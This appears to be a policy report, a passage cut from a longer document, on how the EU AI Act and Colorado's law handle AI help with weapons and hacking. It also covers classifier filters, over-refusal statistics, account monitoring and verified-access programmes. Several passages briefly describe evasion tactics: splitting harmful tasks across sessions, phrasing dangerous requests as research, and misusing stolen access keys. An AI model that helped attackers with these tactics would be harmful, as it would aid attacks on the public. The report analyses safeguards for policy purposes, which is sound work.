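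Suppose a company advertises an assistant "for every task at work", and the assistant can rank job applications. If none of the company's documents rules this out, the assistant is high-risk because recruitment is on the list. It remains high-risk even if the company adds a line to its terms of service forbidding the ranking of applicants, so long as its advertisements still show a manager using the assistant to draw up a shortlist, because the Commission looks at the overall presentation. To avoid high-risk status, the company must state the limit clearly and concretely in all its materials. It must do the same for credit scoring, exam grading and every other listed use that its general description would otherwise cover.

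If the company has never mentioned weapons, its silence does not affect the classification, because paragraph 12 adds only "high-risk use cases" to the intended purpose, and those are the uses the Act already lists. In the notation above, paragraph 12 can enlarge *P* but does not change *L*. An assistant could therefore be high-risk because it might rank accountants, but not because it answers questions about pathogens or server flaws.

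The EU's courts may also not accept paragraph 12. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies, and the Commission would partly replace this with uses the provider could foresee and failed to exclude. This reading is persuasive for a company that advertises its assistant for every task, since that includes recruitment, but weaker for a company that has said little about what its assistant is for. Borak (2026), in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*, reported that business groups feared the draft would put too many systems in the high-risk class, including general-purpose AI. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

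The guidelines are also late. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to provide them by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance software, the Commission extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* (2026), by a London law firm, mentions no formal timetable, only a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect. On 12 November, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still referred to draft guidance. No final version appears to have come out since, so nobody outside the Commission can yet know whether it will include paragraph 12.

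### An indirect route through Article 9

If paragraph 12 does survive, it could have a side effect. An assistant that is high-risk because of recruitment is subject to all the duties for high-risk systems, and one of these deals with misuse. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system for as long as the AI system is in use. Its second paragraph sets out four steps:

- (a) identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose;
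- (b) evaluate the risks that may arise from intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
- (c) evaluate any other risks that emerge from data gathered after the system is on the market;
- (d) adopt targeted measures against the risks identified under (a).

Step (b) arguably covers help with weapons. A provider could hardly call such requests unforeseeable when Anthropic and OpenAI already test their models for this danger. Article 9 covers risks to health and safety in general, so it can include risks to people who never use the assistant. It is limited to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but providers can reduce this one by training a model to refuse some requests and adding filters that block others.

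It is less clear that the provider would have to act on what it found. Step (d) covers only the risks in step (a), which arise from intended use. But Article 9(5) calls for the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated pursuant to paragraph 2", as far as technically feasible, and paragraph 2 includes misuse. A provider could argue that Article 9(5) only explains how to choose the measures in step (d) and cannot widen them. A regulator could answer that making companies evaluate misuse would be pointless if they could then ignore the result.

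A court might also read "misuse" more narrowly, to cover only misuse in recruitment, such as relying on the assistant's scores for a job it was never tested on. Article 8 ties the high-risk requirements to the intended purpose, and Article 9(8) requires tests that suit that purpose. There is arguably a duty to evaluate weapons misuse, but a duty to prevent it is doubtful.

Even on the most generous reading, this would be a poor way to control the danger. Two companies could sell assistants built on the same model, one allowing customers to screen job applicants and the other excluding every listed use in all its documents. The assistants would give identical answers about pathogens, but only the first company would have any duty under Article 9. It could escape that duty by copying the second company's exclusions, without changing any answer about biology or hacking. If regulators interpreted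 Article 9 more strictly, companies would have more reason to do this.

Under Article 25, a recruitment agency that adapted the second company's assistant for shortlisting candidates could become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to consider whether someone might misuse the model for weapons, even though it did not train the model and may not be able to test it.

The timing weakens the route further, because the Annex III duties begin only on 2 December 2027. The Legal 500 notes that systems already on the market by then come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Developers update their assistants often, so this exemption may not last long for any one product, but it would give lawyers another point to dispute.

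### Colorado's list of decisions

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, leaves the same gap, although its definition of a high-risk system does not depend on the provider's stated purpose. Legislators later postponed its start from February to the end of June 2026, and the 2024 text may no longer describe the duties that apply in Colorado. The comparison is still useful because American legislators, writing for a different legal system, arrived at a similar list.

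Under that text, a system is high-risk if, once deployed, it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision affects whether a consumer can get education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or affects their cost or terms. The law's main aim is to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment that results from the use of AI.

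Colorado's definition, unlike the EU's, can cover uses the developer never intended. A general assistant could fall within it if an employer let the assistant choose between job applicants. But answering a question about a pathogen or a server flaw is not a decision about anyone's job, loan or home, so help with an attack still falls outside the definition. The gap would therefore remain even if the EU stopped relying on intended purpose, as long as its list consisted mainly of decisions about people.

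The Colorado legislators also addressed assistants directly, exempting technology that answers consumers' questions in natural language if an acceptable-use policy forbids it to generate discriminatory or harmful content. The exemption does not cover an assistant that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. It does not require developers to test whether an assistant follows the policy.

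## Can weapons and hacking be added to the list?

EU legislators could add help with weapons or hacking to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but the European Commission cannot add weapons on its own. Such an entry would also be hard to word. If it named weapons development as a purpose, it would cover almost no provider. Naming pathogens as a subject instead would cover every capable assistant and much medical and research software.

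### What the Commission can add on its own

Article 7 lets the European Commission amend Annex III by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself using a power given by the legislators. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first annual review of the list, restates the two conditions for a new entry. Providers must intend the systems for use in one of the eight existing areas, and the risk of harm must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

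The first condition rules out weapons, because none of the eight areas concerns weapons, biology or chemistry. Hacking fits slightly better, since critical infrastructure is one of the areas. The Commission could perhaps add AI intended for testing whether an intruder could break into a power grid's network. But that entry would apply to the security firms that help the grid's operator defend itself, not to a general assistant that an attacker uses against the grid, if the assistant's provider has never mentioned power grids.

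Help with weapons might well meet the second condition. The Act requires the Commission to consider the severity of a harm and its probability. A hypothetical use with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. AI that grades exams, which is already on the list, probably causes no deaths. But the European Commission also says a new entry needs "a demonstrable and comparable risk", and nobody can demonstrate a one-in-10,000 chance by pointing to past cases.

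Under Article 97, as amended by the Omnibus, Parliament or the Council can also block a delegated act by the Commission within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. Either can revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. Otherwise, the power lasts until August 2029 and then renews for another five years unless one of them objects.

Adding a ninth area would require new legislation. *Article 112*, the Act's review clause as published online by the European Commission, requires the Commission to report by 2 August 2028 on whether to extend the existing areas or add new ones. The Commission could propose an area for weapons or hacking before then, because the article also requires it to propose amendments if necessary. Even if legislators agreed quickly, providers would have no duties under the new entry until the Annex III rules begin to apply in December 2027.

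### The first annual review

Article 112 also requires the Commission to assess every year whether to change the listed uses or the prohibited practices. The Commission published its first assessment on 20 May 2026, almost 22 months after the Act entered into force. Most of the evidence was about a year old, because the Commission had consulted national governments in May and June 2025 and the public in June and July. Most of the governments that took part saw no need to change the prohibitions, and many said the same about Annex III. They thought it was too early to judge rules that nobody had yet enforced.

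One member state suggested considering a ban on AI systems intended for creating or spreading malware that might damage critical infrastructure, expose databases or threaten fundamental rights. The European Commission replied that other EU legislation, such as the Cyber Solidarity Act and a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover these risks sufficiently, but it flagged the suggestion for further monitoring. The 2013 directive is a criminal law aimed mainly at attackers, so it does little to make providers of general AI assistants test or restrict those assistants.

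A member state also wanted Annex III to include AI that public authorities use to grant permits, such as licences for firearms or for work with explosives and chemicals. The Commission found little evidence that such systems should be classed as high-risk. Even if it had agreed, the new entry would have covered systems that assess applicants, so it would not have applied to an assistant answering someone's questions about explosives at home.

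The public consultation drew 547 responses, and around a fifth of the respondents proposed changes to Annex III. Several wanted the entry on critical infrastructure to extend beyond safety components. That might cover more of the software that runs a power grid, but not an AI assistant that an outsider uses to attack the grid. None of the suggestions the European Commission describes concerned AI that helps people make weapons.

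### Counting harms that have already happened

The Commission also looked for harms that the lists had missed. It used a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which uses AI to collect reports of incidents, mostly from the media. The database held 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025. The European Commission sorted them into six groups:

1. incidents outside the scope of the Act;
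2. incidents that the rules for regulated products probably address;
3. incidents that the transparency duties probably address;
4. hypothetical risks that had caused no harm when someone reported them;
5. incidents that the prohibitions may address;
6. incidents that Annex III may address.

The Commission examined only the last two groups further. They contained roughly 1,100 incidents, about 30% of the total, and about two thirds of these concerned the prohibitions. For each incident, the Commission asked whether the existing lists covered it and, if not, whether it met the criteria for an addition. This led it to flag sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation.

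The method works for harms that happen often. It cannot register an attack with a biological weapon that has not yet happened, because the database would either contain no report of it or contain a warning that the Commission would set aside as hypothetical. A simple calculation shows how little the absence of such an attack proves. If AI-assisted attacks with mass casualties occurred independently at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of seeing none in the 17 months that the Commission studied would be

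*e*^(−17*λ*/12).

At one attack per decade (*λ* = 0.1), the chance of recording no attacks in 17 months is 87%, and at one per century it is almost 99%. At the usual 95% confidence level, an empty record over that period rules out only rates above about two attacks a year. The other 3,791 incidents do not improve this estimate, because deepfakes and scams are almost no evidence of how often biological attacks occur. The rate may also rise as models improve, and the period ended before developers released any of their 2026 models.

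The Commission had reasons to set hypothetical cases aside, since anyone can imagine a disaster and companies would bear the cost of the resulting rules. It also acknowledges that the databases are incomplete and contain unverified information. But evidence about a danger can come before a disaster. Before anyone was hurt, the laboratory trial with 153 novices and the attacks on simulated networks measured what people or models could do. Article 112 allows for such evidence, since it requires the Commission to take account of findings from "other relevant bodies or sources".

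Incident reports are more useful for cyberattacks, because these attacks do happen. In November 2025, after the Commission's study period had ended, Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign that used Claude Code. The next assessment, due in 2026, could include it. The Commission might again decide that other laws cover the problem, but it has asked national authorities to consider whether the prohibitions adequately address "malicious and specific applications with a high potential for misuse".

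### Why legislators could ban sexual deepfakes

The review did identify a possible gap for AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. Parliament and the Council were already working on it, and the Omnibus bans such systems from 2 December 2026. Criminal law already covered some of this conduct, but the legislators still wanted a duty on providers. The Commission's reply about malware is therefore not a decisive argument against a similar duty for hacking.

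The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the law, gives the exact conditions. The ban covers systems intended to generate the forbidden material, and also any other system if both of these conditions hold:

- the system's design, training or capabilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification;
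- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Providers may still develop the underlying technical ability. The European Union lists safeguards they could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing the material.

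This ban works because the output is itself the harm. A realistic sexual image of a real person violates that person's dignity and privacy even if the user does nothing else with it. An investigator can also recognise such an image, so getting one on two successive requests shows that the system does what the law forbids.

Recognition is not always this easy, because a sexual image of an adult doesn't show whether that person consented, just as an answer doesn't show what the asker plans to do with it. But the person in the image can say whether they agreed, and the European Union expects providers of systems intended for such images to distribute those systems in a way that lets people collect and demonstrate consent. Other providers can avoid the question by refusing all sexual images of identifiable people, and most users would lose little. But a provider that refused every question about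 pathogens would fail doctors, students and people who are ill.

A correct answer about how a pathogen spreads injures nobody when the assistant gives it, and an investigator cannot tell from reading it whether it will help a literature review or an attack. A tester can run a program to see whether it exploits a flaw in a server, but the existence of such a program may do no harm, since the server's maintainer may need it to confirm that the flaw is real.

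### An entry that names the purpose

Suppose legislators nevertheless created a ninth area and considered two invented entries for it:

- **Entry A:** AI systems intended to assist weapons development.
- **Entry B:** AI systems capable of answering questions on pathogens.

| Product | Entry A | Entry B |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant whose terms forbid weapons work | No | Yes |
| General assistant with no safeguards, sold for office work | No | Yes |
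| Hotel booking assistant built on a large general model | No | Yes, unless the hotel restricts its subjects |
| Search assistant for a medical library | No | Yes |
| Tutor for nursing students | No | Yes |
| Tool openly sold to civilians for making weapons | Yes | Only if it can discuss pathogens |
| Software made exclusively for armed forces | No, outside the Act | No, outside the Act |

Entry A covers only companies that openly sell civilians help with weapons. Few companies would do this, and those that did would probably not prepare the technical documentation. The entry does not cover an assistant sold for office work, even one with no safeguards, because its provider does not intend it to help with weapons. The member state's proposal on malware has the same weakness, since it also concerned systems "intended" for a harmful purpose. It might cover a malware-writing program sold to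 criminals, but not a coding assistant that can write the same malware.

The duties would also be a poor fit for a product that did fall under Entry A. A provider may sell a high-risk system once it meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy, so a seller of weapons advice would have to show that its advice worked. To keep such a product off the market, legislators would have to add it to the prohibited practices.

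A hacking entry for AI "intended to assist intrusion" would cover many security firms, because they sell tools intended to break into their clients' networks with permission. If legislators wrote "unauthorised intrusion" instead, they would exclude these firms, but also almost every other provider.

### An entry that names the subject

Entry B avoids the problem of intent, but it covers far too much. Any useful assistant has been trained on text about infectious disease, so its provider would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. The suppliers of the library's search assistant and the nursing tutor would have to meet them too, even though those tools may offer nothing beyond a textbook. Some suppliers of narrow tools could claim an exemption under Article 6(3), but the European Union would still require them to document their reasoning before sale and to register the system.

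Entry B could also miss important software. A program that designs proteins and returns only sequences may not "answer questions" in the ordinary sense. The equivalent entry for hacking, "capable of finding flaws in code", would cover every good coding assistant and many programs developers use to check their own work.

Even providers covered by Entry B might not have to prevent weapons misuse. They would intend their assistants to explain pathogens to honest users, so using them for an attack would still count as misuse. It would therefore still be unclear whether Article 9 requires providers to reduce the risks of misuse or only to evaluate them.

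Legislators could narrow Entry B by naming particular pathogens or techniques. The entry would then not cover the nursing tutor if it taught only basic hygiene, but it would cover the library, whose readers include people who study the most dangerous diseases. The two people in the opening example would still get the same answer, since both were asking about the same pathogen.

### Borrowing the wording of the ban

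The Omnibus offers a better model than either entry. Legislators could prohibit the supply of a system if substantial help with a biological weapon was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacked adequate safeguards. This would cover the office assistant with no safeguards, whatever purpose it was advertised for. It would not apply to the hotel or the library if their products gave no substantial help, or to a provider whose safeguards worked.

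Someone would still have to decide what counts as substantial help. An investigator can recognise a sexual image by looking at it, but how much a biology answer helps depends on who receives it and what else that person has. This makes uplift hard to measure, and a regulator could not repeat Hong and colleagues' eight-week laboratory trial for every product on the market.

Legislators could instead require developers to test a model once, before companies build products on it, and to add safeguards if it exceeded a set level of capability. The hotel and the library could then rely partly on the developer's tests. But the duty would depend on what the model could do, so it would no longer belong on a list of uses.

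## Can a rule tell a harmful question from a harmless one?

A rule cannot reliably separate harmful questions about biology or hacking from harmless ones by their wording, because someone who means harm and someone who doesn't can ask the same question. A provider can improve its guesses by reviewing an account's whole history instead of a single question, or by checking who the user is. But both methods also block or inconvenience honest people, especially scientists and security workers, whose questions most resemble an attacker's.

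### The same words from both sides

A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to release a virus may ask the same question, word for word, about how to grow it. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this example to show how alike beneficial and dangerous work can look. It also mentions captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed after isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

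Defenders of computer systems have the same problem. To check that a patch has fixed a newly announced flaw in the server software, a hospital technician needs to know how the flaw works. An intruder who hopes to break in before the hospital installs the patch needs the same explanation.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what reading the question can add:

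odds of malice after reading = odds of malice before × P(text | malicious) / P(text | harmless)

The fraction compares how likely a malicious and a harmless user are to write that text. If both are equally likely to write it, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A better filter wouldn't help, because the text doesn't show which kind of user wrote it. Filters work only because attackers write differently on average, for instance by stating their aim or asking for something that honest users rarely need. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. They can also spread a harmful task over many requests that each look harmless.

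### Ten true alarms and ten thousand false ones

Even when attackers write differently from other users, they are so rare that most alarms will be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant receives 10 million biology questions, 10 of them malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. The filter would raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so a flagged question would have roughly a one-in-1,000 chance of being malicious.

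In general, let *π* be the share of questions that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious questions that the filter catches, and *f* the share of harmless questions that it flags. The share of alarms that are true is then

*πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

When malicious questions are very rare, the share of alarms that are true is close to *πs*/*f*. Catching all of the malicious questions instead of 99% would barely change that share. For half of the alarms to be true, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless question in a million, a thousandth of the rate in the example.

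Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the provider does with the flagged questions. If each wrongly blocked question takes up a minute of someone's time, 10,000 of them waste about 167 hours. That is a small loss if blocking prevents an epidemic, but it might not, because the attacker can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Closing accounts or calling the police would be much harder to justify when about 999 in 1,000 of the flagged questions are harmless.

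The provider can do better by judging accounts over time. Suppose the 10 million questions come from 100,000 accounts with 100 questions each, and one account asks all 10 malicious ones. If false alarms occur at random, almost 10% of honest accounts will have at least one, but only about 15 of them will have three or more. The attacker's account will almost certainly have that many. A reviewer would then need to read about 16 accounts, one of them malicious, instead of 10,000 flagged questions. Counting accounts instead of questions raises *π* from one in a million to one in 100,000, and requiring three alarms lowers *f* from 0.1% to about 0.015%.

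This improvement relies on the generous assumptions that an attacker uses only one account and that false alarms occur at random. An attacker who asked one question from each of ten accounts would look like the thousands of honest users with a single false alarm. Virologists ask suspicious-looking questions every working day, so counting alarms may mostly identify them instead of attackers.

### Is safety a property of the model?

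The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that nobody can make a model safe against misuse by changing the model alone, because misuse depends on context and an attacker can keep that context from the model. They made the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, while the danger is in the linked web page, which the model never receives. To avoid writing phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Similarly, most of a bioterrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, so a model could be certain not to help only by refusing all bioengineering questions. They conclude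 that most defences belong where attackers use the output. Email scanners are one such defence against phishing, and suppliers that screen DNA orders do something similar for biology.

They allow a few exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally included sexual images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person shown consented. They still think it is worthwhile for developers to refuse all nudes.

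A developer can prevent some misuse without knowing the context if people are willing to give up the harmless uses as well. The disagreement is then about how much that loss matters. It matters little for nudes and is unacceptable for emails, with biology somewhere in between. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, and it did not substantially relax this until August. That is close to the outcome Narayanan and Kapoor had used to show the limits of building safety into models. Anthropic made it more tolerable by having a less capable model answer the blocked questions.

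The essay is a good argument against a law that forbids models to help with weapons, since developers could comply only by blocking much legitimate work. It is weaker against a law that uses a model's capability to decide which companies must take precautions, because those precautions can include defences outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to give early warning of what new models would let attackers do. They also want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A reply to their essay, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts that many measures belong outside the model but argues that some make sense at the model level.

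The lack of context is no reason to prefer a list of uses to a duty based on capability, because use-based rules have the same problem. They can work for recruitment because an employer knows it is using an assistant to rank applicants, and the law can hold the employer responsible. With weapons, only the attacker knows the purpose, and the attacker will not declare it. A regulator who relies on the provider's stated purpose has less information than a filter, which at least has the user's words.

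The essay is also out of date in one respect. A model that writes an email receives little information about what happens next, but recent models have carried out whole intrusions in tests. During an intrusion, a model works inside the target's network and may identify the organisation that owns it, but it still cannot determine from the network whether that organisation hired the user to look for weaknesses.

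### What filters refuse

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and several add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check questions and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described an early version from Anthropic, trained on written rules about what to allow. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, presented its successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). A check that uses little computing power now screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which needs more of it and evaluates each answer together with the question.

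Outside firms, including Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, have measured the safeguards on Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives results from both. Anthropic published its own average when it released the model.

| Safeguard | Tested on | Share refused or sent to another model |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Ordinary traffic | 0.38% |
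| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam | 1.50% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level exam | 26.05% |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Ordinary traffic | 0.05% |
| Fable 5 at release | User sessions | Under 5% on average |
| Fable 5 at release | Artificial Analysis's mixed tasks | About 8% |
| Fable 5 at release | Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

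For 10 million ordinary requests, the newer classifiers would reduce refusals from 38,000 to 5,000. They also seem hard to defeat. In more than 1,700 hours of trying, no tester found a method that got answers to all eight weapons-related questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

But averages over ordinary traffic include millions of people who never ask about advanced science. The 2025 system would have blocked about a quarter of the answers for a chemist whose work resembled the graduate-level exam. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to defeat, so some of the errors came from the filter's limited ability to interpret chemistry. Better filters can remove those errors, but they cannot tell an honest user from an attacker when both would ask a question in the same words.

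The published false-positive rates also understate how often harmless questions from specialists are blocked, because Anthropic counts a false positive only when a classifier blocks something outside the topics Anthropic meant to block. After Anthropic's August update, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology questions to another model, mainly because everyday questions about health and education were no longer blocked. Fable 5 still would not answer professional questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design. Blocking a vaccine researcher's harmless question on one of these topics counts as a success.

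Changing the rules can also reduce false positives. In September, Anthropic reported 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, partly because it had started to let users look for software flaws, though not develop attacks on them. That change helps the hospital technician, but also an intruder who only needs to find the flaw.

Filters can be compared by the ratio *s*/*f*, which shows how much an alarm should raise suspicion and was 990 in the invented example. *BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a screening layer for AI agents that design genetic sequences, measured how often three Claude models refused to engage with toxin sequences and with harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences, a ratio of 11.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had a ratio of 2.2 because it also refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused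 almost nothing of either kind. Recognising a dangerous sequence is easier than recognising a dangerous person, and even a perfect toxin filter would have blocked the scientists who developed captopril.

### What an account's history can add

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to judge each question as it arrives. An analyst can read hundreds of questions from one account, take time over them, and sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened.

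Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking campaigns and work on conventional weapons. Some groups split their work across sessions so that no single session would reveal the purpose. In a case about buying goods for Russian defence customers, the requests seemed "individually mundane". Investigators connected the sessions anyway, and Anthropic banned the accounts and shared information with authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate.

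These cases show that monitoring finds some of the misuse that filters miss, but they don't show how much of it, because Anthropic can describe only the groups it noticed. A ban can also come too late. One group had already built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

In biology, even a long history may not show what someone intends. The same report includes five cases in which Anthropic banned researchers' accounts. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes the cases as advanced research with potential dual-use applications. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes scientists using the models to create potential biological weapons. Only the second description suggests a harmful aim. A ban on any research that could lead to a weapon may be sensible for the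 most dangerous work, but a scientist with good intentions can still break it.

Account history can also count in a user's favour. Anthropic says it is starting to consider signs that an account is trustworthy, so that its classifiers block fewer legitimate requests.

### Checking who is asking

A provider can check the person asking instead of the question. This lowers *π*, the share of malicious questions in the formula, among approved users. The provider can then loosen the filter for them in a way that would be dangerous for the general public.

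In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that verifying and patching flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It said it could not yet offer such capabilities to everyone because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards.

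OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to individuals as well. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the programme started in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels. OpenAI introduced two of these levels in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on general models for ordinary defensive work. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations models trained for advanced security work, such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw.

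OpenAI measured how often its models would carry out a set of advanced requests, many of which an attacker might also make. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The requests were the same in each case, so OpenAI was deciding largely by who was asking. Under Blue, even an individual who passes all the checks gets almost none of these requests answered.

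Applicants must satisfy OpenAI about their identity and planned work, and promise to test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI doesn't approve everyone who completes the steps. Individuals must also protect their accounts with a physical security key. This matters because a thief who takes over a verified account gets the trust its owner earned. Anthropic's misuse report describes criminals who used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

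Verifying users does not reveal their intent either, since a qualified scientist or security tester may have bad motives. Neither company appears to have published how many approved users later misused their access. The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that verified access helps defenders, but there is little public evidence on how well it keeps attackers out.

### Privacy, exclusion and private power

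Verified access requires people to give up some privacy. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must show government identification and go through identity checks like those banks use. Filters intrude on privacy even without verification. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, check everything the model reads, including users' files.

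OpenAI can reply that identity checks are optional, since anyone may keep a standard account. This is reasonable for most users, but a security tester whose normal work is blocked has little choice. As a partial answer for businesses, Anthropic plans to let them keep the data its safeguards need in cloud storage they control. Individuals have no equivalent so far.

In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic accepts the need for safeguards but complains that they block ordinary biomedical research. The academic also fears that trusted access will favour selected institutions and leave out researchers in countries such as Brazil. This is only one person's complaint, but a provider will find it easier to verify a famous university than a small laboratory abroad.

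Developers reply that these researchers can still use less capable models while access expands. In August Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it is developing with the US government. Other biologists and chemists must use its Opus models for professional work until they gain access. The loss is moderate if Opus is nearly as good for their research, but larger if the best model would have saved them months. Working with one government may also make it harder to open the programme to scientists in other countries.

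Small organisations that defend their own systems may lack money and staff. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* notes that volunteers who maintain widely used software have long gone without the best security tools, and argues that access to AI should not depend on budgets. In response, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments and small banks. OpenAI also lets approved security firms use its restricted models on behalf of customers, so a small company can benefit without having to qualify for access itself.

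These measures address the objection about cost better than the one about scale. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces, while Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need the most advanced tools. Even if only 200,000 needed them, OpenAI would have reached 1%. Anthropic also predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards. If they did, attackers could use those models without approval while some defenders were still waiting for theirs.

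Private companies also decide who counts as legitimate. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, objecting that the public relies on AI companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Companies can restrict access without telling anyone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited the use of Fable 5 for developing advanced language models, and made the limits visible only after researchers protested. Anthropic apologised and said it had made the wrong trade-off.

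OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute access to an earlier cyber model to test its capabilities and safeguards. But testing a model is different from reviewing its decisions about applicants. OpenAI considers, among other factors, whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which gives it a lot of discretion. Its rules direct people whose requests were wrongly blocked to its own support staff and mention no outside body that could hear an appeal.

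Legislators could set the criteria themselves and require an independent appeal, as they might for a licence to handle explosives. They would also need to consider false refusals when they require safeguards. A company that could be fined for helping an attacker but would lose almost nothing by refusing a virologist would have good reason to refuse most virologists.

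## How do the EU's systemic-risk duties cover these dangers?

The EU AI Act addresses AI help with weapons and cyberattacks mainly through its duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. These providers must assess and reduce such risks before releasing a model, however their customers plan to use it. Providers that follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to these duties, decide how much risk is acceptable but must justify their decision to the Commission.

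### How the model rules entered the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022 the Council adopted a text that covered general-purpose AI, and in June 2023 Parliament adopted a different one. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023), a note the Spanish presidency prepared for the final talks, compares the two texts. The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems that might be used in high-risk systems, so it still relied on the list of high-risk uses. Parliament's Article 28b applied to the underlying models, then often called foundation models, before anyone built them into a product.

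According to the presidency, both texts were meant to divide responsibility more fairly between companies along the supply chain. A small firm that turns a large model into a recruitment tool cannot inspect the model's training, so it needs information from the developer. That problem would exist even if no model could help with a weapon. The presidency's compromise draft of 28 November 2023 came closer to addressing weapons and cyberattacks, because its definition of systemic risk included "risks to national security, public policy and public health". The draft singled out the most capable models on the grounds that people might not know or understand their outputs at release.

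Several member states, including France and Germany, wanted the law to focus on the risks of AI systems instead of models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* (November 2023). Those two countries and Italy then pressed for codes of conduct in place of binding rules. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the issue in a 22-hour session on 6 and 7 December. While talks on other parts of the Act continued, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* described the deal as close to a Commission compromise between binding rules and codes. Agence Europe later reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The final Act looks more like the compromise, since it has binding duties and a voluntary code that providers can use to comply with them.

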